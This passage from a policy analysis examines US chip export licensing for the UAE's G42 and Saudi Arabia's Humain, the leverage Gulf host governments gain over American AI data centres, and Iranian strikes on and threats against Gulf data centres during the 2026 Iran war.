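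According to Just Security, Emirati officials have promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". TNW cites a Bloomberg report of 4 September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and were also considering a new entity in the United States. They had made no final decision, and G42 would not comment on confidential discussions. No sale appears to have followed by early December, four months before the deadline.

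American majority owners with full voting rights could choose the directors, replace the managers and order an audit that G42 could not refuse. An American parent company would have to answer subpoenas from US courts and Congress, so American investigators could get customer records more easily than they can from an Emirati firm. More of the profits would also go to Americans.

The chips would remain in Abu Dhabi, however, where the UAE controls the land, electricity supply and police and could pass a law that conflicted with the American owners' instructions. Tahnoon would also remain national security adviser. If he kept a large minority stake with special voting rights, or if G42 still depended on government contracts, he could have more influence over the company than its nominal owners. The value of a majority sale would therefore depend on its terms on voting, management and access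 to records. G42 already has American investors, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, and their stakes have not given Washington the control it seems to want.

BIS could amend the rule and require licences from an American-owned G42, just as it could from Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary. TNW therefore goes too far in arguing that ownership attracts G42 because it is the only arrangement that needs no renewal, and so turns a licence into a property right. Ownership would still make new licence requirements less likely, because American shareholders would lose money and complain to Congress. Washington would gain more direct control over G42 but lose some of its ability to threaten the company.

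### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

Saudi Arabia remains in group D:4, so Humain and every other Saudi buyer need a licence for advanced chips. American companies also need one to install such chips in the kingdom. Humain can use its November 2025 approval, subject to its conditions, but must apply again for more chips. The programme of about 27,000 chips that it announced in October 2026 may fit within the original 35,000, depending on how powerful the chips are and how many Humain has already received.

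BIS has not explained why it did not give Saudi Arabia a similar rule. Freifeld's Reuters report noted only that Saudi Arabia and Israel were outside the favoured group. BIS's reasons for upgrading the UAE may partly explain the difference. It cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its trade controls and its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. Saudi Arabia is a major non-NATO ally but not a Major Defense Partner. Another likely reason is that Abu Dhabi had a bigger project waiting for chips and had spent longer negotiating security measures with Washington.

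Weak Saudi export controls can't fully explain the decision, since the UAE is the only A:5 member outside the international export-control groups. Saudi ties to China are not an obvious explanation either. Humain announced its model with the Chinese developer MiniMax after the July rule, so that project could not have influenced the decision, though it may influence the next one.

Just Security doubts that a rule favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel can last, and expects both countries to ask for the same treatment. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become a template for other countries in the region. The firm also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule as a whole. Without a general standard, each country has to negotiate its own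 terms.

The United States therefore has more leverage over Riyadh than over Abu Dhabi, because it still has a valuable concession to offer. If it grants Saudi Arabia a similar exemption without asking for limits on Chinese access to Humain's chips, it will lose its best chance to get them.

### Whether the threat is believable

Washington's threat to withhold chips works only if the Gulf governments think it might actually withhold them, and its past conduct gives them some reason to think so. The late-2023 export controls halted or delayed flagship projects in both countries and frustrated their policymakers, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations. The Trump administration also kept G42 waiting for months after announcing that it would let the company buy chips.

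Refusing to sell would cost Nvidia relatively little. An order of 35,000 chips is 0.6 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, and a year of the full Emirati quota would be about 8 percent. Because chips are scarce, Nvidia could probably sell many of them to other buyers.

Chris McGuire, who led work on chip export controls in the Biden White House, objected that the July rule would worsen the chip shortage and slow American AI development, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). The shortage also makes a US threat to cut off Gulf buyers more believable, because a supplier with other customers waiting loses little by turning one away. If chips became plentiful, the threat would be less believable, and Nvidia would have more reason to fight for its Gulf sales.

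American companies are due to receive most of the UAE's chips, so a ban on chip exports to the whole country would hurt them more than it would hurt G42. Washington could target G42 alone, but G42 probably owns the chips that OpenAI is due to use at Stargate UAE, so even this narrower measure would delay OpenAI's expansion.

The administration's own goals further weaken its threat to stop selling chips. When the Commerce Department approved the November sales, it said they would promote American dominance in AI and promised to keep supporting such exports. Because the administration counts each sale as a success, it would have to convince Abu Dhabi that it is willing to damage its own policy to punish a breach.

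Individual licences give Washington more leverage than a general exemption because each sale needs BIS approval, so the buyer has to keep officials satisfied. Under an exemption, sales continue until BIS stops them. To end the exemption for Emirati ministries, BIS would have to publish a new rule singling out a close military partner and defend it in public.

The obstacle to revoking a country's status is more political than legal. BIS issued the July rule without public comment because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such actions from the usual procedure, and it could presumably withdraw the rule just as fast. But officials who would quietly delay a licence over a minor problem may hesitate to revoke a country's status over it, so small breaches could go unpunished.

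The expiry date on G42's approval restores much of the lost pressure, because the company will need licences again in April 2027 unless BIS acts. The deadline does not apply to UAE government agencies, so a ministry could still buy chips for its own data centre. It could not simply have G42 buy them on its behalf, because BIS's approval does not cover contractors. The UAE would have trouble replacing G42's expertise this way, but a lapse would not cut the country off completely.

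A total cut-off has another weakness, because chips age slowly. G42 follows American rules on its existing chips partly because it wants more. If Washington ended sales for good, G42 would lose its strongest incentive to obey while nearly all those chips still worked. It could then earn money by renting them to customers it had previously refused, though American law would still forbid some of this. Washington should therefore prefer penalties it can reverse, such as a delayed shipment or a smaller allowance, so that the buyer always has something to gain by returning to the agreed terms.

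Over time, repeated threats would encourage the Gulf states to look for other technology partners. ECFR advises European and Gulf governments to work together to resist technological pressure from both Washington and Beijing. Just Security cites MGX's backing for a Paris data centre linked to the French AI company Mistral, and Aramco's investment in Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers, as early signs of such diversification. But neither Mistral nor Pasqal makes a substitute for Nvidia's chips, and China cannot yet supply substitutes at this scale. For the next few years, the Gulf states can reduce their dependence on American models and cloud companies more easily than on American chips.

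### What analysts wanted and what Washington obtained

In mid-2025, Lawfare published one of the more specific lists of what the United States should ask for in exchange for chips. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* recommended that Washington also formalise oversight of the deals and fit them into one international framework. The table compares these requests with what the two states are publicly known to have given.

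| Request | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Clear security conditions for companies that receive chips | Security controls at G42 and a monitoring pilot, but no licence conditions on new chips for approved buyers | Unpublished conditions on Humain's licence |
| Less reliance on Chinese suppliers by those companies | G42 removed Huawei's equipment before the 2025 deal | Humain promised not to buy from Huawei |
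| Limits on investment in Chinese AI and chip companies | G42 gave up its stakes, but a related company took over their management | None known |
| American clouds in place of Chinese ones in government | None known | None known |
| Investment in US data centres to match what is built in the Gulf | Promised, without a published amount or deadline | General investment pledges |
| Joint financing of American-led technology in poorer countries | Nothing new announced with the July rule | None known |
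| Formal oversight within a wider framework | A joint working group, with most terms unpublished | No published framework for oversight |

Some terms may be secret, so Washington may have got more than the table shows. On the public record, it did best when it asked one company for a specific change while that company was still waiting for approval. Both companies made their concessions on Huawei before they had permission to buy, and G42 announced its monitoring system when it still needed licences. They may have had other reasons too, but the timing is consistent with their making concessions to win approval.

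Washington has obtained much less from the two governments. It has not persuaded either of them to move public services off Chinese clouds or to stop investing in Chinese AI, and there is little sign that it made chip exports conditional on either step. It then gave Emirati ministries an open-ended exemption. Moving Abu Dhabi's public services platform off Tencent's cloud would have been a natural condition for letting the same government buy unlimited American chips.

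The April deadline gives BIS another chance to bargain, but mainly over G42. BIS could extend the approval for a year at a time in return for an independent security test, published rules on Chinese customers and a working version of the monitoring system. If it makes the approval permanent as soon as Americans own 51 percent of the shares, it will have used its remaining leverage to change the company's owners and will have to rely on them for everything else.

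## What leverage the Gulf gains by hosting compute

Washington decides who may buy American chips, but once the chips are running in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, the host government controls the land, the power supply and local law. In May 2025, shortly before Trump's trip to the region, *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) warned in Foreign Policy that the United States might exchange its old dependence on Gulf oil for a new one on Gulf computing.

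They argued that if one AI company builds where energy and capital are cheap, its rivals will feel pressure to follow, even if Washington licenses only American companies. An industry that could have grown in the United States would then end up under governments with different interests. They also thought the risk unnecessary, because faster permits would free up American sites and allies such as Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway have plenty of energy.

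They would have let American companies build some data centres with firms like G42, as long as the largest operations stayed in the United States and Emirati companies could train only models a generation behind the best. Phillips-Robins had advised the Biden administration's commerce secretary on technology policy, so he was defending an approach close to one he had worked on.

CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* quotes David Sacks's answer that American cloud companies would own and operate most of the computing power, and that the UAE would pay for at least as much in the United States. American ownership does make some kinds of pressure more damaging for the host to apply, but the buildings are still on the host's territory.

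### Seizing a site

The most drastic thing a host could do is seize a data centre. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns that undemocratic governments could expropriate large data centres and use the AI inside them for their own ends. The first phase of Stargate UAE, with about 250,000 H100 equivalents, could run a frontier model for a great many users.

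Because cloud companies manage their machines over a network, staff in America could respond to a seizure by canceling logins, deleting the encryption keys that make stored data readable and stopping the software that assigns work to the chips. These controls protect data and models fairly well against a clumsy seizure, but a government that planned ahead might cut the outside connection first and try to copy whatever models the chips were holding. Remote controls do little to protect the hardware, which the host could probably wipe and restart with its own software and an open-weight model.

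From then on the site would decline, because large clusters need a steady supply of spare parts and software fixes from American companies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that AI systems also need frequent updates to remain competitive, so a stolen copy would fall behind. The host would presumably also lose access to new American chips.

If the UAE seized Stargate UAE, it would partly be seizing Emirati property, since G42 probably owns the chips and its subsidiary built the halls. At Epoch AI's price for the first gigawatt, the first 200 MW would cost about $7.6 billion. G42 could cut off OpenAI's access just by breaking a contract, and the Emirati government could call this a commercial dispute. OpenAI would lose computing power, but not the capital an American company would lose if it owned the site.

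Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conceded in 2025 that a government would struggle to nationalise several companies' data centres and combine them to train one model. That was one reason they wanted Washington to divide the chips among several owners.

Saudi Arabia's history suggests a slower way to take over data centers. Between 1973 and 1980, it bought out the American owners of the oil company Aramco in stages and kept using their expertise. A similar forced purchase would suit a Gulf government better than a raid, because the engineers and suppliers might stay.

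### Cutting the power

A power cut would be easier to order and reverse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, which helps explain how quickly the country builds. The same officials could tell a utility to reduce supply and blame a fault or high summer demand. Backup generators usually cover outages of hours or days, not months.

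Cutting the power would hurt the host too. In the financial model behind *The Compute Coalition*, a 100 MW site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At that rate, a month without power at a 200 MW site would cost nearly $400 million in revenue, some of it G42's, while the chips kept ageing. The damage to later phases could be worse. More than four of the Abu Dhabi campus's five gigawatts are still unbuilt, and American companies would think hard before renting that capacity after a politically motivated cut.

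A Gulf government would lose much less from a short interruption, or just a hint of one. An American company might also keep quiet about this kind of pressure to avoid alarming its customers or investors.

### Changing the law or the price

A host can also tax a data centre, insist on local partners, restrict where data may go or demand access to it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, and that even close allies' laws do not always match American interests. Such an order from the UAE or Saudi Arabia could leave an American company unable to obey both the host government and its own.

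A legal order has clear advantages over a power cut for the host. It can produce useful information, breaks no contract and may stay secret. The host would lose business if customers found out, but it would not have to shut anything down. Of the means available, the host seems most likely to use this one, perhaps without regarding it as pressure.

Both Gulf states have proposed "digital embassies" as a safeguard. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* explains that these would let foreign governments and firms keep their data and systems under their own national law, wherever the machines are. That would reassure customers if a treaty with real penalties backed it, but the UAE or Saudi Arabia could repeal any protection that rests only on its own law.

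A Gulf host clearly has room to raise prices for a company that has already moved in, because relocating is slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that doubling the price of electricity would cost a 100 MW American site $441 million over its life, while opening a year late would cost $543 million. If relocating meant a year without the chips, a company would rather pay double for its power than leave. These figures are only a rough guide to Abu Dhabi because the model describes an American site, and a long contract would limit what the host could charge.

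In what political economists call an "obsolescing bargain", bargaining power shifts from the investor to the host once the investor has built. With an oil field, that shift can last for decades. AI chips wear out within a few years, so the American company can decide fairly soon to leave instead of replacing them, and the host has to consider that when deciding what to demand.

The Gulf's leverage from hosting compute depends largely on the contracts. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* argues that hosting hardware is different from governing it, and that financing and operating agreements determine who controls access, prices and data. Most of those terms are unpublished for the Gulf campuses. CSET finds that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships differ significantly in how much operational control the Americans have, so a safeguard in one country may not exist in the other.

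### How much American compute is exposed

The damage any of these threats could do depends on how much compute American companies have outside the Gulf. If a 200 MW site shut down, a company with 400 MW in total would lose half its computing power, while a company with 10 GW would lose 2 percent. The useful measure of dependence is therefore the share *s* = *G*/*T*, where *G* is the compute American companies use in the Gulf and *T* is the compute they use worldwide.

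For late 2026, *G* is about 300,000 H100 equivalents. That counts the first phase of Stargate UAE, the 50 MW that Humain has promised an American customer, and the much smaller amount Microsoft has in the UAE. Some of these chips are not yet running.

No one has published a figure for *T*, but it can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 35 million H100 equivalents will be running worldwide at the end of 2026. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If American companies use the same fraction of the world's compute today, they have about 26 million H100 equivalents, and the Gulf's share is just over 1 percent.

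The Gulf's share of American compute, *s*, also determines how long recovering from its loss would take. If American compute doubles every year, the sites outside the Gulf would need −log₂(1 − *s*) years to grow back to the total before the loss. The table shows this delay for the present and for some plans.

| Case | In the Gulf | American total | Share | Setback if all of it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
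| End of 2026 | 0.3 million H100 equivalents | 26 million | 1% | 6 days |
| OpenAI's announced plans | 1 GW | 20 GW | 5% | 4 weeks |
| 2030, with the whole Abu Dhabi campus built | 4 GW | 75 GW | 5% | 4 weeks |
| 2030, adding all of Humain's 1.9 GW | 5.9 GW | 75 GW | 8% | 6 weeks |

OpenAI's total comes from AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, which reports plans for 10 GW of Nvidia systems and another 10 GW with the chip designer Broadcom. The rows for 2030 assume that AI data centres worldwide use 100 GW, that American companies still have three-quarters of this, and that they get 80 percent of the Abu Dhabi campus. Giving them all of Humain's capacity is deliberately generous. If growth in American compute slowed to a doubling every two years, the setbacks would be twice as long.

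These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that wouldn't change the conclusions much. Today the Gulf could cause a problem for one American company but not hold up American AI as a whole. By 2030 the UAE alone might be able to cause a compute shortage lasting about four weeks, if it has built the whole Abu Dhabi campus. Saudi Arabia could add about two more weeks if the two states acted together, which is hard to imagine given how often they back opposite sides.

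The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) forecasts that the six Gulf monarchies will take between 5 and 10 percent of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. The forecast covers more countries than the table and includes all customers, but its figures are of the same order as those in the table's later rows. The Diffusion Rule's 7 percent allowance would have capped each American company's exposure to any one Gulf state at about the same level, but no American rule now sets such a cap.

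The matching investment that Sacks praised would not keep the Gulf's share low either, since it promises only one gigawatt in the US for each one in the UAE. The share is low because of everything else American companies are building at home, and such building is becoming less popular. In a Gallup poll that AGSI cites, 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area. An Annenberg survey found that opposition had risen from 49 to 61 percent in four months. If states start to refuse sites on a large scale, the Gulf's share could rise even if the Gulf builds no more than it plans to.

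Electricity supply limits this leverage, though. Losing a quarter of the 75 GW, or about 19 GW, would set American AI back by five months. But running 19 GW all year would take about 165 terawatt-hours of electricity, a fifth of what all six Gulf monarchies generated in 2023. The Gulf would have to build a very large number of power stations to supply it, and Washington would notice before they were finished.

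### Training can go anywhere, but it moves slowly

Losing the same share of compute can do more or less harm depending on what the chips are doing. Companies serve customers from many data centres, each with a copy of the model. When one fails, software can send its requests to another within minutes if the other has spare capacity. Customers in the region would wait slightly longer for answers, and everyone might face tighter limits on use. Requests from some customers, such as government ministries, may not be transferable abroad because their data has to stay in the country.

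Brookings notes that training depends less on location, so a company can choose almost any site for it. But moving a training run after it has started is harder, because it needs one large block of chips with fast connections between them, and such blocks are seldom idle. Engineers regularly save a copy of the half-trained model, so if they lost access to the site, they would lose only the most recent work. They would still have to displace another project from a cluster or wait for a new one, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that building a data centre in the United States takes about two years.

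An interruption in the Gulf would do the most harm if it hit the main training run of a company with no spare cluster. American companies could avoid this by using Gulf sites mainly to serve customers. The proposal by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy to keep the largest operations in the United States would have much the same effect. It would also keep the newest model weights away from a host that might want them, at least until companies released the models to customers.

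### What the oil embargo does and does not show

Supporters and critics of hosting compute in the Gulf both often compare it to oil. Mohammed Soliman argues for investment by saying "Compute is the new oil" in the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. Critics treat the comparison as a warning because Gulf states have already used oil to coerce other countries.

In October 1973, Arab oil producers, including Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States because it was resupplying Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. The cuts removed less than a tenth of the world's supply, but the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country or bloc could similarly do real damage with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute, if it could credibly threaten to take that compute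 offline.

The UAE has also used a site it hosts as leverage in an unrelated dispute. In 2010 it made Canada leave Camp Mirage, a base near Dubai that supplied Canadian troops in Afghanistan, after Canada refused to give Emirati airlines more landing rights. Canada found other supply routes, but at some expense. The episode is a closer precedent than the 1973 oil embargo for what a data center tenant in Abu Dhabi might face, though Canada had much less to offer the UAE than the United States does.

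The oil comparison fails in several ways. The producers of 1973 earned more from the oil they still sold, and they could sell the rest later. A government that idles a data centre gets neither benefit, because it cannot recover the lost computing time and the chips keep losing value. The producers could also pump oil without anyone's permission, while Gulf data centres depend on chips whose export Washington can block. CSIS argues that no country can capture compute at a single point. Compute depends on chips, software, energy and buildings, and the Gulf controls only some of these.

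Oil can be produced only where it is found, while a company can build a data centre wherever it can find power. But compute is more exposed to disruption than oil in one respect, because it can't be stored. After the 1973 oil embargo, the United States filled salt caverns with an emergency reserve of crude. The nearest equivalent for compute would be to leave expensive chips idle.

As with oil, hosting compute may give the Gulf influence without an embargo. Long after 1974, American presidents treated Saudi Arabia with care because they might need its oil. Brookings worries that if training clusters became concentrated abroad, the United States could take on new commitments to defend them, and it cautiously compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips. American companies with billions of dollars in Abu Dhabi would also have a reason to lobby against any US quarrel with the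 UAE, for example over Sudan. The Gulf could gain this kind of influence with a smaller share of compute than a cut-off would require, because the influence works through a few powerful companies.

### Shares in the AI laboratories

Gulf funds also own parts of the companies that make frontier models. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Humain has invested in xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI.

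MGX's stake in Anthropic is probably tiny. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reports that in February 2026 MGX was negotiating to put hundreds of millions of dollars into a funding round of more than $20 billion. MGX then joined a $65 billion round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. At that valuation, $1 billion would buy about 0.1 percent of the company and cover less than a month of its compute spending, which is at least $1.25 billion a month.

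A small shareholder cannot tell a company what to do or take its money back. It can only sell its shares to someone else. Its real influence comes at the next funding round, when a laboratory that needs cash may hesitate to offend a wealthy fund. Semafor expected all three companies to go public in 2026, which would make them less dependent on any one investor because they could raise money on the stock market.

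Semafor reports that Anthropic first ruled out money from the region on moral and national-security grounds, then reversed itself. Amodei's January essay, published between the refusal and the $65 billion round, urges caution about very large data centres in countries with weak legal safeguards. That view is compatible with taking the money, because a shareholder with a fraction of a percent has far less control over a company than a country that hosts its data centres. But the reversal shows that a laboratory can set aside its principles on Gulf money when it needs enough capital.

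OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic because it has taken money from MGX, which Tahnoon chairs, and is also due to use Stargate UAE, its largest planned site in the region. Tahnoon controls the company that hosts that site. Neither tie would matter much alone, but together they give him several ways to raise a complaint with OpenAI before it becomes public.

### Autocratic governments and frontier AI

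Some critics would object to the Gulf campuses even if the hosts never threatened anyone, because they think no autocratic government should have a large part in frontier AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that autocrats have always needed skilled workers, who may demand rights, and armies, which may turn on them. AI could reduce the need for the workers and make it cheaper to watch everyone else. They add that governments that punish people for reporting bad news are more likely to hide failures, which raises the risk of a serious accident with a powerful system.

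This argument applies most strongly to a government that develops frontier AI itself. Amodei ranks undemocratic countries with large data centres third among the groups that worry him, behind China and democracies that lead in AI. Most of these undemocratic countries have no company that makes frontier models, so they could run the best AI but not improve it. He accepts that data centres there could help democracies compete with China if companies from democracies control them. He has a commercial interest, because he heads a company that needs compute and investors.

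Domestic surveillance is a more immediate worry. CSIS describes two Emirati systems, Falcon Eye in Abu Dhabi and Oyoon in Dubai, that use thousands of cameras and software to recognise faces and interpret behaviour. The police use them for everything from traffic offences to national security, in a country that severely punishes political dissent. Language models would add the ability to read what people write. Amodei imagines a government using AI to search its citizens' communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, even those who have never said so openly.

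Intelligence analysis in a country the size of the UAE would not take a gigawatt of computing capacity. In 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged that tens of thousands of advanced chips would be enough for sophisticated analysis, and that limits at that level were impractical because a government could rent as much capacity elsewhere. G42 and Humain each won approval for 35,000 chips that November. Making the campuses smaller would therefore do a lot to limit American dependence on the Gulf, but very little to protect residents from this kind of analysis.

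Supporters of the deals reply that American involvement is better than the alternative. In the Middle East Institute's *Why US Should Build Data Centers Dubai and Riyadh*, Soliman warns that China will quickly fill the gap if Washington turns away willing partners because they are not democracies. Lawfare sees the deals as a chance to tie the Gulf states and their capital more closely to American technology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) takes a middle position and recommends building secure data centres with both states under safeguards that prevent them from overtaking the United States in compute.

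The argument that China would supply what America refuses is strongest for surveillance. China cannot supply enough chips to fill a campus the size of Stargate UAE, but Huawei could supply the few thousand that a police system needs. An American refusal would probably not protect Emirati dissidents, and it would leave American companies with no say in how the system worked.

American companies' say over how Gulf governments use AI now depends on what the companies sell. When OpenAI or Microsoft runs a model as a service, it can forbid certain uses, look for violations and close accounts. Those rules stay in force only as long as the company is willing to lose a government customer. If Nvidia sells chips to an Emirati ministry, the ministry can run an open-weight model on them without any American company seeing what it does. BIS has not reviewed such sales individually since July 2026, so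 it no longer has a regular occasion to ask what the chips are for. For engagement to keep American rules in force, Washington would have to write rules on surveillance into the terms for these buyers and find a way to check compliance.

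## The Iran war of 2026 as a test of the partnership

During the war, Iran carried out the first attack on an American data centre in the Gulf. Host governments could also seize, tax or shut one down. The war forced the UAE and Saudi Arabia to decide how much to risk for the United States, so their conduct in it is better evidence of their reliability as partners than most of their diplomacy.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 in a campaign Washington calls Operation Epic Fury. Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. A fragile ceasefire held in early May. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that collapsed within days, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts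 Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026) reported that Iran kept attacking US allies until late July and stopped after American strikes paused.

By December the two sides had neither made peace nor returned to full-scale fighting. Trump said on 9 November that the war was "militarily, effectively over", but commercial traffic through Hormuz was still about 65 percent below its prewar level, according to Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026). A week later, *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) cited former US negotiators, European officials and Gulf sources who thought fighting could resume before diplomats found a way out. On 3 December American forces destroyed an Iranian sea drone that was trying to lay mines, according to *US destroys another Iranian sea drone in Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Pavithran,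 Menon and colleagues).

### What each state did for the United States

The UAE received the clearest official credit. When BIS eased chip exports in July, it wrote in the Federal Register that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury". BIS did not say what the UAE had done, and it was justifying a decision that favoured the country.

The UAE also seems to have carried out its own attacks on Iran. Saudi officials complained to Washington about Emirati attacks in the first days of the campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom*. In May, Il Post's *I paesi arabi del Golfo non si sono solo difesi* (2026) cited international media reports that the UAE and Saudi Arabia had both secretly struck Iran. The Journal's account depends on unnamed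 officials, but the Saudis would have gained little by inventing an attack that American intelligence could check.

Saudi Arabia supported the American campaign militarily and diplomatically, and Iran attacked the kingdom too, according to a New York Times report summarised in Ynet's *Saudi pressed Trump to halt naval Hormuz mission* (2026). Ynet also cites a Reuters report, based on two Western and two Iranian officials, that the Saudi air force then bombed targets in Iran in late March. The claim is fairly strong because officials on opposite sides agree on it. Reuters could not confirm the targets, and a senior Saudi foreign ministry official did not directly address whether the strikes took place.

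One of the Western officials described the raids as "tit-for-tat strikes in retaliation for when Saudi Arabia was hit". They therefore show that the kingdom will defend itself, but not that it will fight for American aims. The UAE's reported attacks may not show that either, though they came earlier and Washington praised the UAE's help in a regulation.

### The Saudi refusal in May

On 4 May the United States began Project Freedom, an operation to protect commercial ships passing through Hormuz. It had not consulted Saudi Arabia before announcing the operation, and Saudi officials told US Central Command that American forces could not use the kingdom's airspace for it. They feared that Iran would target Saudi Arabia and that the ceasefire would break down. Trump spoke to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman on each of the first three days, but the United States ended the operation within 48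 hours.

The two American newspapers disagree about who backed down. The Times reported that the crown prince refused to back down. The Journal reported that Saudi Arabia had closed its bases as well as its airspace, and that it relented after the White House threatened to withhold interceptors the kingdom needed against Iranian missiles and drones. The accounts may differ because Riyadh restored access only after Washington had given up the mission. Both newspapers reported the refusal and the end of the operation, and both relied on American officials, who had their own reasons to blame Riyadh.

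This dispute is a useful precedent for data centres. Saudi Arabia had supported the war for two months but withdrew the use of its territory when it thought a new American operation would endanger it. A Gulf government could make the same calculation about a data centre that runs software for the US military, and ask the American operator to move that work elsewhere while leaving the rest of the site alone. Washington would then lose access when it most wanted it, even without a general break with the host.

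A country under missile attack can run short of interceptors within days, so the American threat to withhold air defence was more pressing than a ban on new chips, which takes months or years to hurt. But such a threat also gives a partner under fire a reason to look for other protectors.

US officials told the Journal that they were considering moving some forces out of Saudi Arabia to countries that had helped more. The quarrel may also have contributed to Washington's decision to favour the UAE alone in July, though BIS has not said so. It did no lasting damage, since the State Department approved the sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia in September.

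### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE before sunrise on Sunday 1 March, the second day of the war, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. Amazon did not announce the cause until late on Monday 2 March.

Accounts of the damage also differ. Soliman counts two damaged sites, one in the UAE and one in Bahrain, while some reports say that drones or missiles struck all three. Amazon, the best source on its own buildings, said that drones had "directly struck" the two Emirati sites and that another had landed near the one in Bahrain (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

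The attacks took the sites offline and disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026). Late on Tuesday 3 March, Amazon was still reporting progress in restoring the Emirati sites, so recovery took at least two and a half days. Repairs to the buildings presumably took longer. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions and route internet traffic away from the UAE and Bahrain.

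The disruption stayed fairly local because Amazon spreads out its data centres so that others can take over when one fails. It groups them into regions, each with at least three separate zones up to 100 kilometres apart. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing several data centres in one zone could leave too little capacity to handle all the work.

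A large AI cluster has less of this protection because a training run is hard to move to another site. Damage to two buildings caused Amazon only minor regional problems, but similar damage could affect the entire first phase of Stargate UAE, which consists of two buildings.

### Iran's reasons and its later threats

Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Kahn reported that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence tasks. But nobody has established publicly that the damaged sites did any of this work, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they did.

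RUSI still considers it highly likely that Iran chose the Emirati sites on purpose, since its drones can reliably hit buildings that large. It suggests that Iran wanted to make the Gulf less attractive to investors, to see whether American or Israeli military systems would falter, and to disrupt daily life. An American company was a particularly useful target because technology shares have driven much of the growth in the US stock market.

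After the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the Revolutionary Guard considered legitimate targets. It named the offices and infrastructure of Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Oracle and Nvidia are partners in Stargate UAE.

Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, renewed the threat in the autumn. On 11 October the Associated Press reported his warning that Iran could attack cables, data centres and AI facilities if intense fighting returned. The next day Iran's state broadcaster published an interview with him, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (PressTV, 2026). In late November he told CNN that if Trump resumed the war, Iran would target the data centres American companies were building in the region, according to i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if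 war resumes* (2026). Stargate UAE, which was then almost ready to open, fits that description.

Rezaei told CNN, "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet." He predicted that the attacks would cause a financial crisis worse than the crash of 1929. Stephen N R notes in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei offered no evidence and that the American AI industry does not depend only on the Middle East. The prediction is not credible while the Gulf holds about 1 percent of American companies' compute, though a strike could still frighten investors more than the damage would justify.

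The change in Iran's reasoning affects how companies might protect themselves. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made Gulf investment in data centres a "loyalty test" and then gave the buildings a military use. American companies could strengthen the sites' legal protection by keeping military work out of them, because the laws of war forbid attacks on purely civilian buildings. This would also make the sites safer if military use were Iran's only reason to attack them, but Rezaei's threat in November was economic, and an attack on a purely commercial campus would serve an economic aim just as well.

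### How many drones get through

Soliman reports that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May. Of these, 150 missiles and 253 drones were recorded as impacts, so about 93 percent of the missiles and 95 percent of the drones caused no recorded impact. He concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible at present".

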